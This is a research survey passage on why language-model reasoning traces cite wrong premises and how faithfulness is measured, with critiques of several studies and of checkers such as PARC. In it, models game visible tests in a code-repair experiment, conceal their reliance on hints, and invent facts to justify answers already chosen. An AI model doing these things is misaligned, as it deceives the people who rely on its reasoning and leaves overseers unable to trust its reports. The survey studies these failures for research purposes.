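Models learn many facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. A model may later accept a conclusion because it resembles something in that text, even if the stated premises don't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this *attestation bias*.

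McKenna and colleagues' test replaces a premise with an unrelated one about the same people or places. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. Models were more likely to accept the unsupported inference when they had said its conclusion was true, by a factor of 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

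Names seem to trigger the remembered facts. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the genuine inferences in the original sentences. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with random ones of the same kind, which left the logic unchanged, it recognized 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so later training cannot have caused the bias.

The bias toward familiar conclusions persists in newer models. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model accepts bad inferences when the conclusion is familiar. The difference was 26.0 percentage points for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 15.1 points when the prompt guided it through the reasoning. Training on valid inferences about false events, such as Steve Jobs being assassinated in London, cut the difference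 to 7.6 points. This is good evidence that reliance on memory contributes to the errors, because memory was a poor guide to the answers during training.

#### Plausible and valid

A related bias is the *content effect*, in which how believable a conclusion is influences judgments of whether it follows from the premises. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid if any canines exist, but its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 64 types of these three-sentence arguments, called syllogisms.

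When Qwen2.5-32B answered without a reasoning trace, it correctly judged all the valid syllogisms with believable conclusions, but only 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones. Averaged over valid and invalid syllogisms, its accuracy was 34.8 points higher when believability matched validity. Reasoning step by step cut this gap to 9.6 points. For Qwen3-14B, the gap fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition with 960 syllogisms. The competition scored each system by dividing its accuracy by a penalty that grew with the content effect.

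Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. They took the difference between the average activations for "valid" and "invalid" verdicts as a direction for validity, and found another direction for plausibility. The two were much alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and a control concept, whether one category contains another, was only 0.10 to 0.13.

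Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its judgment of validity, and adding the validity direction could change its judgment of plausibility. Content effects were larger in models where the two directions were more similar. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) suggests a related mechanism, in which components that carry world knowledge interfere with others that process syllogisms independently of their content.

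#### What knowledge leaves unexplained

In most of these experiments, the model judges a finished argument, and a model that accepts a bad argument might not write one. When a model writes out its own reasoning, the same bias could lead it to skip a premise, by stating a familiar conclusion without support, or to invent a fact. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which a model justified an inference with the invented premise that an animal cannot chase itself.

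But remembered facts cannot explain why InstructGPT invented a rule about rompuses. PrOntoQA allows a more direct test of whether remembered facts replace the context, because it has versions with true statements, false ones such as "All mammals are cats", and made-up words. If this replacement happened often, accuracy should be much lower with false statements than with made-up words, but Saparov and He found it only slightly lower. Accuracy was much higher with true statements and did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five, apparently because InstructGPT could use background knowledge to skip steps. In these experiments, knowledge mostly helped the model reach the answer despite its weak planning.

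Some invented facts come from confusing one form of argument with another. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* reports that models trained on syllogisms fabricated premises when they seemed to mix up two types of syllogism whose conclusions have the same form. The fabricated premises would have suited the other type. Replacing familiar terms with unfamiliar ones should reduce errors due to memory but have little effect on these errors.

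### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a valid trace and an invalid one the same reward if they reach the same answer. If a trace about Ada invents a door code and correctly concludes that she can enter, the reward makes the whole trace more likely, including the invented code.

Such training still discourages some bad steps, because they often lead to wrong answers. The average penalty for a type of step is the difference it makes to the chance of a correct answer:

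P(correct answer | trace without the step) − P(correct answer | trace with the step).

If traces with invented facts are right 70% of the time and comparable traces without them are right 80% of the time, answer-only rewards penalize invented facts by 10 percentage points. The penalty for a harmless redundant premise, such as Ada's bicycle, is close to zero. If a guess is sometimes right and declining to answer never earns a reward, training favors guessing. If this explanation is correct, answer-only rewards should remove redundant premises least and should encourage models to fill gaps in a problem.

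The evidence that answer-only rewards contribute to these errors is mostly indirect. Some of InstructGPT's correct proofs contained invalid steps, which such a reward would not penalize. DeepSeek-R1's tendency to answer GSM8K problems with a missing number, rather than decline them, is also consistent with this explanation, as are the invented lemmas in LogicGraph.

However, reasoning models generally make fewer of these errors than their predecessors. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3, kept finding correct paths at larger lookaheads than V3 did, and Rameshkumar and colleagues found that reasoning models invented connections much less often than other models. Longer traces may explain some of this improvement. Answer-only rewards may preserve or increase the errors, but they are not the original cause, because LLaMA and PaLM models trained without reinforcement learning also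 make these errors.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for correct answers with sound steps, and then compare the errors in the two models' traces that reach the right answer. To measure redundant steps, researchers could use the method from *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's written proof with the shortest proof found by a logic program.

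### What happens before the first step

The explanations so far rest mainly on models' outputs. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model represents which quantities it needs before it starts to write. They trained a small model, similar in design to GPT-2, entirely on computer-generated word problems with solutions that contained only necessary steps. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, a solution for Y leaves out E.

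The model answered 99% of new problems of the same kind correctly and almost never computed an unnecessary quantity. To find out how, Ye and colleagues used *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read specific information from a model's activations. They kept the language model fixed, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and checked that probes on an untrained model did much worse.

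After the model had read the question but before it had written anything, a probe could usually identify which quantities the answer needed. The probe was at least 94% accurate on problems of the usual kind. The model also represented which quantities depended on which others, including quantities irrelevant to the question.

#### Errors in the plan

The model rarely made unnecessary calculations, so Ye and colleagues also tested it on problems after replacing the original questions with different ones. On these problems, it sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. When the question came after the problem, the probe was 90% to 96% accurate over all quantities. But among the unnecessary quantities the model went on to compute, the probe had labeled 51% to 83% as necessary. Many redundant steps therefore began as errors in the model's internal plan, before it wrote its first word.

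The results for wrong answers are less clear. Ye and colleagues looked at the first incorrect quantity in each failed solution and say that errors occur mainly because the model represents a quantity as ready to compute when it isn't. The probe for whether a quantity was both ready and necessary was wrong in about 40% to 60% of these cases, far above its usual error rate of 1% to 2%, but this explanation still doesn't account for many of the first errors.

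Probes can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. A stronger test would change the model's internal label for a quantity and check whether the model then includes that quantity in its solution.

The number of layers in a model, which process the text one after another, seems to limit how far ahead it can plan. A model with 16 narrow layers solved harder problems than one twice its size with 4 wide layers. Early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question, while later layers also identified more distant ones. This fits Aoki and colleagues' finding that models choose worse premises when the answer is far away. Ye and colleagues add that a model needs fewer layers if it writes out its planning, which may partly explain why reasoning models can handle larger lookaheads.

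#### How a model selects a fact

*A Implies B* (2024) studied Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models, which had general training. A typical problem states that A or B implies C, that D implies E, that A and D are true, and that B is false. The question is whether C is true. The proof needs the first rule and the fact about A.

The researchers changed the question from C to E, copied activations from one version of the problem into the other, and measured how much the copied part shifted the model's first word toward the other answer. They concentrated on *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text. In the Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, different heads did four jobs in sequence:

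- Some located the rule that the question was about.
- Some moved information about that rule to the place where the answer would begin.
- Some attended to the relevant facts.
- Some selected the variable that the proof should mention first.

The Gemma model wrote correct proofs for about 83% of the "or" problems and Mistral-7B for about 70%. When the models made mistakes, the first word of the proof was always wrong, such as "B" when the relevant fact was about A, so the error began with choosing the wrong premise rather than with earlier mistakes in the proof. Tracing which of the four jobs failed in these cases would help distinguish explanations such as finding the wrong rule and finding the right rule but picking the wrong fact.

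The Mistral and Gemma models did most of the relevant processing after they reached the question, while the model studied by Ye and colleagues worked out dependencies before it. Training may explain the difference in timing. *A Implies B* also trained three-layer models only on its logic problem. These models were almost perfectly accurate, but they combined processing the facts with writing the proof, while the larger models used separate components for the two tasks. A general-purpose model may therefore not use the mechanism found in a small model trained on one kind of puzzle.

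## Does the model's answer depend on the premises it cites?

A model that works out part of a solution before writing anything may also choose its answer that early. If so, even a valid trace would not explain the answer, and reading the trace more carefully can't reveal this. Researchers therefore test for it by changing something the answer should depend on and checking whether the answer changes too.

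### Swapping the context

In 2022, Creswell and Shanahan gave models the wrong context. They compared their system, which uses separate models to choose premises and draw inferences, with two baselines that write a proof and then an answer. One baseline, Proof + Answer, was a model trained to do this. The other, EntailmentWriter, was the proof-writing system from the EntailmentBank paper, extended to answer questions.

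For science questions, the researchers replaced the context with the context from another question. For ProofWriter's true-or-false puzzles, they kept the rules and removed the facts, so that no valid proof was possible.

| System | Science, correct context | Science, random context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, no facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creswell and Shanahan's | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
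| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Guessing explains much of the baselines' success with the wrong context. On a science question with four options, like the paper's example, a guess is right 25% of the time, so the baselines' scores of 30% and 23% are weak evidence that they did more than guess. Creswell and Shanahan's system could score below 25% because it was allowed to answer "Unknown". On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the wrong context could hardly lower its accuracy.

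The clearest case is Proof + Answer on ProofWriter, which beat guessing by 15.5 points with the full context and by 11.2 points without the facts. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that it looked for a rule whose conclusion matched the question. Their own system may have used similar clues, because it was almost always right when it answered without the facts. It declined to answer 69.7% of those questions and answered 29.5% correctly.

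Both baselines also tended to write the correct intermediate conclusions but cite the wrong premises for them. EntailmentWriter's last inference on ProofWriter often helped answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected. Creswell and Shanahan tried to prevent this by hiding the question from the model that draws inferences. On the science questions, the model that gives the answer receives only the last inference and the answer options.

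### Removing one step

A context swap tests whether the answer depends on the given statements. To test whether it depends on the written steps, researchers can edit the trace and ask the model for its answer again. Two measures come from this:

- *Step necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- *Step sufficiency* is the share of steps that lead the model back to its original answer when it sees no other step.

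*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines necessity and sufficiency into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. If removing one of four steps changes the answer, and two of the four each recover it alone, the score is 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125. A high score means that the answer needs most of the steps and that few of them are enough by themselves.

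Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. These are some of the results for labeling film reviews as positive or negative and for GSM8K word problems:

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
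| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the general-purpose models write "decorative" reasoning, while o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, uses its steps.

The o4-mini figures look unreliable. The prompt for every test still included the question, so in the sufficiency test o4-mini saw the whole review and one of its own steps, and had to choose between two labels. Guessing would match its original label about half the time, but it did so only 1.6% of the time. Shuffling the steps, which removes no information, changed its label 91% of the time. Losing track of its reasoning would not produce these results. More likely, many of its replies were empty or in a form the scoring program couldn't read, and the program counted them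 as changed answers.

A similar error occurred elsewhere in the study. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics, Claude Opus had an accuracy of 27% and a step necessity of 73% under the first version of the scoring program, and 86% and 3.5% after a correction. Some of the published results still resemble the uncorrected ones. On medical questions, for example, Nemotron-Ultra has an accuracy of 26% and a step necessity of 73%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute such results for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the model actually reaching wrong conclusions, but it would be worth checking the raw replies before accepting that explanation.

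### Why a removed step may not matter

The low scores have a different problem. Suppose someone deletes "Ada holds a key card" from the finished proof and asks the model again whether she can enter. A competent model can derive that step again from P1 and P2, which are still in the context. If it does, the answer stays "yes" and the step counts as unnecessary, even if the model relied on it the first time.

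Another step can also serve as a backup. In a trace that gives both the PIN proof and the escort proof for Emma's vault, every step has a necessity of zero, although the answer may depend entirely on the two proofs. If the last step states the answer, as in some of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, the model can copy it regardless of any changes to the earlier steps.

Basu and Chakraborty answer the point about backups with a calculation. If a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient on its own, then removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd.

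The calculation is backwards. If necessity ≤ 1/k, then k ≤ 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% means there are at most 1,000 routes. There could be as few as two, and the vault example shows that two routes are enough for a necessity of zero.

Madiraju's experiment with worked solutions is direct evidence that models re-derive deleted information. Gemma-4-E2B nearly always recovered when a late value was deleted, but usually gave a wrong answer when the same value was changed. The removal test alone would suggest that the value hardly mattered, but the model used it when it was present.

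Basu and Chakraborty's own results suggest the same thing. Writing out steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, but removing a single step changed its answer less than 4% of the time. They call this pattern *scaffolding* and say that the steps help such a model answer but do not explain how it does so. It is equally plausible that the steps do explain the answer and that the model can replace any one of them.

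Their most dramatic example of scaffolding is less convincing, because the model seems not to have been giving usable answers without written steps. Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on GSM8K with steps and 2% without. But without steps it also scored 3% on film reviews, and 0% in a follow-up, where guessing would score about 50%.

#### Rewarding necessary steps

As a remedy, Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model during training when removing a random step changes its answer. If removal is a poor test of whether a model uses a step, this reward is risky because it penalizes a model that can recover from a missing step or that checks its answer by a second method.

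They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 GSM8K problems, where its average reward was higher than those of the methods they compared it with (−0.14, against −0.34 for rewarding correct answers). They did not measure step necessity after training, but they did track how much removing a step shifted the model's probabilities for the answer. The shift, measured by KL divergence, was 0.0000035, where zero means no change. A safeguard was supposed to intervene if the KL divergence fell below −0.05, but KL divergence is never negative, so the safeguard could not have worked.

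### Inserting bad reasoning

A false step is more informative than a missing one because the model has to follow it, correct it or ignore it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed each argument at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested and let that model continue. They counted only cases where the flawed argument disagreed with the model's original reasoning.

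To pass, a model had to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the insertion, unless the model explained why they differed. The insertion also had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. The 12 open models failed in 49.7% of cases. In most failures, the reasoning after the insertion supported one answer and the model gave another without explanation.

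This demanding test sometimes penalizes good behavior. A model that spots the flaw, says so and returns to its original answer fails the second condition under the published formula, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where Han and colleagues think models often corrected the error silently. A silent correction is a fault in a trace, because the answer does not rest on the argument the reader sees, but it is also a sign that the model was checking that argument.

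#### The effect of reinforcement learning

Basu and Chakraborty say that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best predicts whether a model uses its steps, but Han and colleagues disagree. They compared versions of the same models and found that adding reinforcement learning after training on example solutions lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

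The second comparison is better evidence about training because the underlying model stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty's grouping of models by training method is also doubtful. They class Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning, but they say that xAI has not disclosed this and that they inferred it from the model's behavior, which the classification is supposed to explain. Their DeepSeek examples are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's outputs, without further reinforcement learning.

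Reinforcement learning did not always lower the pass rate. A version of MiMo-7B that had only reinforcement learning passed 58.7% of the time, about the same as the base model's 59.3%. Part of the drop in the other versions could also come from a greater tendency to fix the inserted error without saying so.

### Do simple tasks need steps?

Because the prompt in Basu and Chakraborty's experiment asked for "multiple reasoning steps", GPT-5.4 wrote a five-step argument to classify "very, very slow" as a negative review, which is obvious without the steps. On this task, writing steps lowered accuracy by 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus, and raised it by 6 points for GPT-OSS-120B. If a model can get the answer directly from the question, we should expect low step necessity, and it is weak evidence about how the model handles a proof.

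Basu and Chakraborty wrote test reviews, some with one clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The models depended more on individual steps when the cues conflicted, with step necessity rising from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B.

A different method gives a similar picture. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after every sentence of their reasoning and forced them to answer at once. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the trace in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer. That average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the share of problems on which the answer changed at least once, ignoring changes that lasted only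 a few sentences:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| Problems with numeric answers | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |

Models almost always settle on a tool before they start to reason, but they usually need the reasoning to work out a number. The title therefore fits tool choice much better than numerical answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a first guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time by chance.

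On harder tests, including AIME 2026 problems, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. This reasoning may still have been useful. A check that confirms the answer leaves it unchanged, but it could have found an error. A proof written after the model reaches its answer can also be valid, and a reader who wants to know whether Ada can enter may not care when the model reached it.

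Datta and colleagues use the result to save computation. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, whether its current answer would be its final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe was confident. This saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. Stopping early removes unneeded steps at the end of a trace but does not fix a bad premise near the beginning.

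### Premises chosen to fit an answer

Sometimes the model picks its premises to suit an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

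Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no", reasoning correctly from the hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also usually answered "no", arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In other pairs of reversed questions, models gave the same film different release dates, depending on which date supported the answer they tended to give. These dates were invented, apparently to support an answer the model had already reached.

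Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model strongly favored the same answer to both and leaned the same way on similar questions. The rate of such pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Claude's rate was slightly higher with a much larger budget. On some questions where Claude had said it lacked information with the small budget, it made up grounds for a "yes" or a "no" with the larger one.

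Different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain the release dates but not the typical 18% of inconsistent pairs in which a model used the same facts and changed only its argument. Probes could also partly recover the bias from the models' activations before the reasoning began.

#### Illogical shortcuts

The same paper examines correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then gave the correct answer, that no n from 2 upward works, citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the trace.

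Arcuschin and colleagues compared three reasoning models with three standard models from the same developers. In each pair the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts, and the overall gap was 17.1 percentage points. Memorized solutions can't explain all of the shortcuts, because models also took them on problems from the 2024 exam, which was held after their training data ended. When models retried problems on which they had taken a shortcut, they took one again 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% for problems in general.

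The paper calls these shortcuts unfaithful partly because the stronger models, when asked separately, recognized the steps as illogical. But a model that can find an error when asked may still not have noticed it while writing. Claude might really have guessed from one failed case. The trace would then describe its evidence fairly accurately but misrepresent how carefully it looked, and the deduction would be invalid whether or not Claude noticed the error.

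### Information that bypasses the trace

An answer may also depend on a premise that the trace never cites. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a faithful trace as one in which information passes from the prompt P to the reasoning C and from there to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. This requires three properties:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
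- *Completeness*: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency is desirable here in a whole trace, but Basu and Chakraborty treat it as a bad sign in a single step.

Jia and colleagues tested several measures of these properties on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's output included an admission of using the hint in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. A measure of necessity that blocks the answer's access to the reasoning ranked the DeepSeek model higher, which is another reason to distrust tests based on removal. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt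 or the reasoning, ranked the two correctly. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

#### Training against the shortcut

Jia and colleagues also changed how models learn during reinforcement learning. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, leaves the rewards alone but lets only the reasoning part of each response directly update the model. They tested it in three settings:

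- In arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught a small model to follow the hint and seldom mention it. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the hint much more often and got more problems right when the hint was wrong.
- In code repair, models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. Ordinary training produced reasoning that described general debugging. With CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the reasoning too, but the models still cheated.
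- A model trained on mathematics without hints later followed wrong hints about as often with either method. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the responses that followed a hint reflected it in the reasoning.

In effect, the training makes a model state a bad premise that it would otherwise have used without stating, but doesn't reliably stop the model from using it. This still helps anyone checking the trace, because readers can only object to a premise they can see.

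### Separating faithfulness from efficiency

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) scores detours separately from reliance on something other than the cited steps, because a model's reasoning can have either fault without the other. A language model first identifies the minimal set of earlier steps needed to support each step, taking the problem as given.

They then compare the model's predictions for each step when it sees no earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or all of them. D₂ is the effect of adding the supporting steps, and D₁ is the further effect of adding the rest. *Unfaithfulness* is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), the share of the model's dependence that the logic of the trace does not account for. *Inefficiency* is the share of all dependence that belongs to steps that never lead to the answer.

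To test the first score, Liu and colleagues gave models an answer, said that an expert had endorsed it, and told them not to mention it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a set of mathematics problems, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. Giving the model a secret outline of the solution instead raised unfaithfulness over the whole trace from 17.7% to 18.9%. Both scores rose as expected, but the increases are small compared with the 17.7% measured without any secret. Some of that 17.7% may be harmless, since earlier steps also influence a later step's wording and notation.

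Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. When Liu and colleagues deleted all the steps that did not lead to the answer and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten comparisons. This is better evidence of redundancy than removing steps one at a time, because a deleted step's content may still be available from another unneeded step.

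Deleting those steps from training examples also reduced inefficiency. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's inefficiency was 16.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions and 10.0% after fine-tuning on the pruned solutions, with no loss of accuracy. Training aimed at faithfulness lowered unfaithfulness only from 19.8% to 19.7%. Combining the two methods lowered it to 18.3%, still above the 17.3% measured before any fine-tuning.

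## Can the errors be found by checking a finished trace?

Someone who has only a finished trace can still check whether each step follows from its premises, though they can't edit the trace and have the model answer again. A language model or a solver can do much of this checking if the premises each step relies on have been identified.

### Early checkers

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a set of automatic scores for reasoning traces. Its nine error types include redundancy, missing steps and hallucination, which roughly match the three failures. Many of the scores compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a step counts as poorly grounded if it resembles nothing in the context. But resemblance is a weak test of support, because a step such as "Ada owns a bicycle" can match a sentence in the context exactly and still contribute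 nothing to the proof. To detect redundant and missing steps, ROSCOE therefore needs a reference solution, which raises the earlier problem that a conclusion can have several proofs.

*ReCEval*, by Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), evaluates a trace without a reference. It splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and a classifier estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. ReCEval also measures how much each step raises the probability of the trace's answer, to find unhelpful steps. In EntailmentBank proofs with planted errors, its correctness scores correlated at 0.89 with planted hallucinations, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. On model solutions to GSM8K problems, the correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36.

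Language models were poor judges of whole solutions in 2023. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Ling, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether solutions contained a mistake, and it accepted nearly all of them. To address this, they proposed a format called Natural Program, in which the model numbers the given statements, then writes each step with the numbers of the premises it uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo then checks each step separately.

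| What the checker saw | Sound reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning caught | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole solution | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Hiding the uncited statements raised the average by 12 points. The prompt mattered at least as much, because the average in the last row falls to 53% without a worked example of a check. Hiding statements did not help on a task that joins the last letters of several words, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and little can be hidden.

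In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly computed 0.46 inches for April but cited only the statement about the difference. The checker correctly rejected the step because the cited premise doesn't give the March figure. Filtering out such traces slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, which is a reasonable tradeoff for anyone who wants sound traces.

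### PARC, step by step

Natural Program works only if the model writes in the required format. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues, called PARC (for "premise-augmented reasoning chains"), recovers the premises from an ordinary solution:

1. *Find the premises.* For each step, a language model identifies the earlier statements needed to verify it.
2. *Check the step.* A language model looks for calculation errors in the step by itself. It then looks for logical inconsistencies between the step and its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
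3. *Walk the graph.* The links from premises to steps form a graph. If a step passes its own check but one of its premises is incorrect, the program labels it an accumulation error.

The model can identify all of a step's premises at once or consider each earlier step separately. Checking pair by pair takes 190 questions for a 20-step solution and usually does worse. On correct GSM8K solutions, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. On solutions with wrong answers, both recall and precision fell. The model often marked indirect premises as direct ones, as if P1 were a direct premise of Ada's second step.

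For example, a trace might prove that Ada can enter the store room but also make an unjustified claim about a bicycle shed. The method would treat the given statements as earlier steps.

| Step | Premises found | Own check | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1. Ada holds a key card | P1, P2 | Passes | Correct |
| S2. Ada has a key to the bicycle shed | P5 | Fails | Native error |
| S3. Ada can enter the store room | S1, P3 | Passes | Correct |
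| S4. Ada can enter the store room and has a key to the bicycle shed | S2, S3 | Passes | Accumulation error |

S3 can be kept because it doesn't depend on S2. The dataset in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) leaves out everything after the first incorrect step, so it would leave out S3.

Suppose the premise finder misses P2. S1 then fails its check and S3 is labeled an accumulation error, although both steps are correct. If the premise finder had instead added P4 to the premises of S1, the labels would have stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore consider recall the most important measure for this task. Extra premises aren't entirely harmless, though, since PARC is meant to beat a baseline checker that sees every earlier statement.

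#### How well it works

Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on PERL, a dataset they built from solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to problems in four mathematics collections. GPT-4o's F1 score for identifying premises was 90.0% on GSM8K and 78.3% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its recall was 94.4% on GSM8K and 89.8% on MATH, higher than its precision in both cases. Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of about 97% on both collections, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B found only about 60% of the premises.

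The correct premises and error labels came from another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 71 and disagreed with 4 premise labels and 5 error labels. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with this stronger model.

Knowing the premises helped models find errors. These are the shares of steps that two models labeled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

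| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it had found | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises it had found | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest improvement is in detecting accumulation errors, which PARC derives from the graph without asking the model to recognize them. A checker that sees the full context could use the same graph, and testing one would show how much of the gain comes from hiding irrelevant statements. The graph can't explain the smaller gain on native errors, so hiding statements probably helps.

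Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results range from a loss of 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a gain of 17.5 points for Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K.

The gain comes with more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, more than half of sound ten-step solutions would have at least one false flag. The smallest models had the largest drops. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct GSM8K solutions fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

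Real errors were also harder to find than planted ones. Using PARC on GSM8K, GPT-4o labeled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions with real errors. ReCEval's high correlations on planted errors therefore probably overstate how well it detects real ones.

#### What PARC can miss

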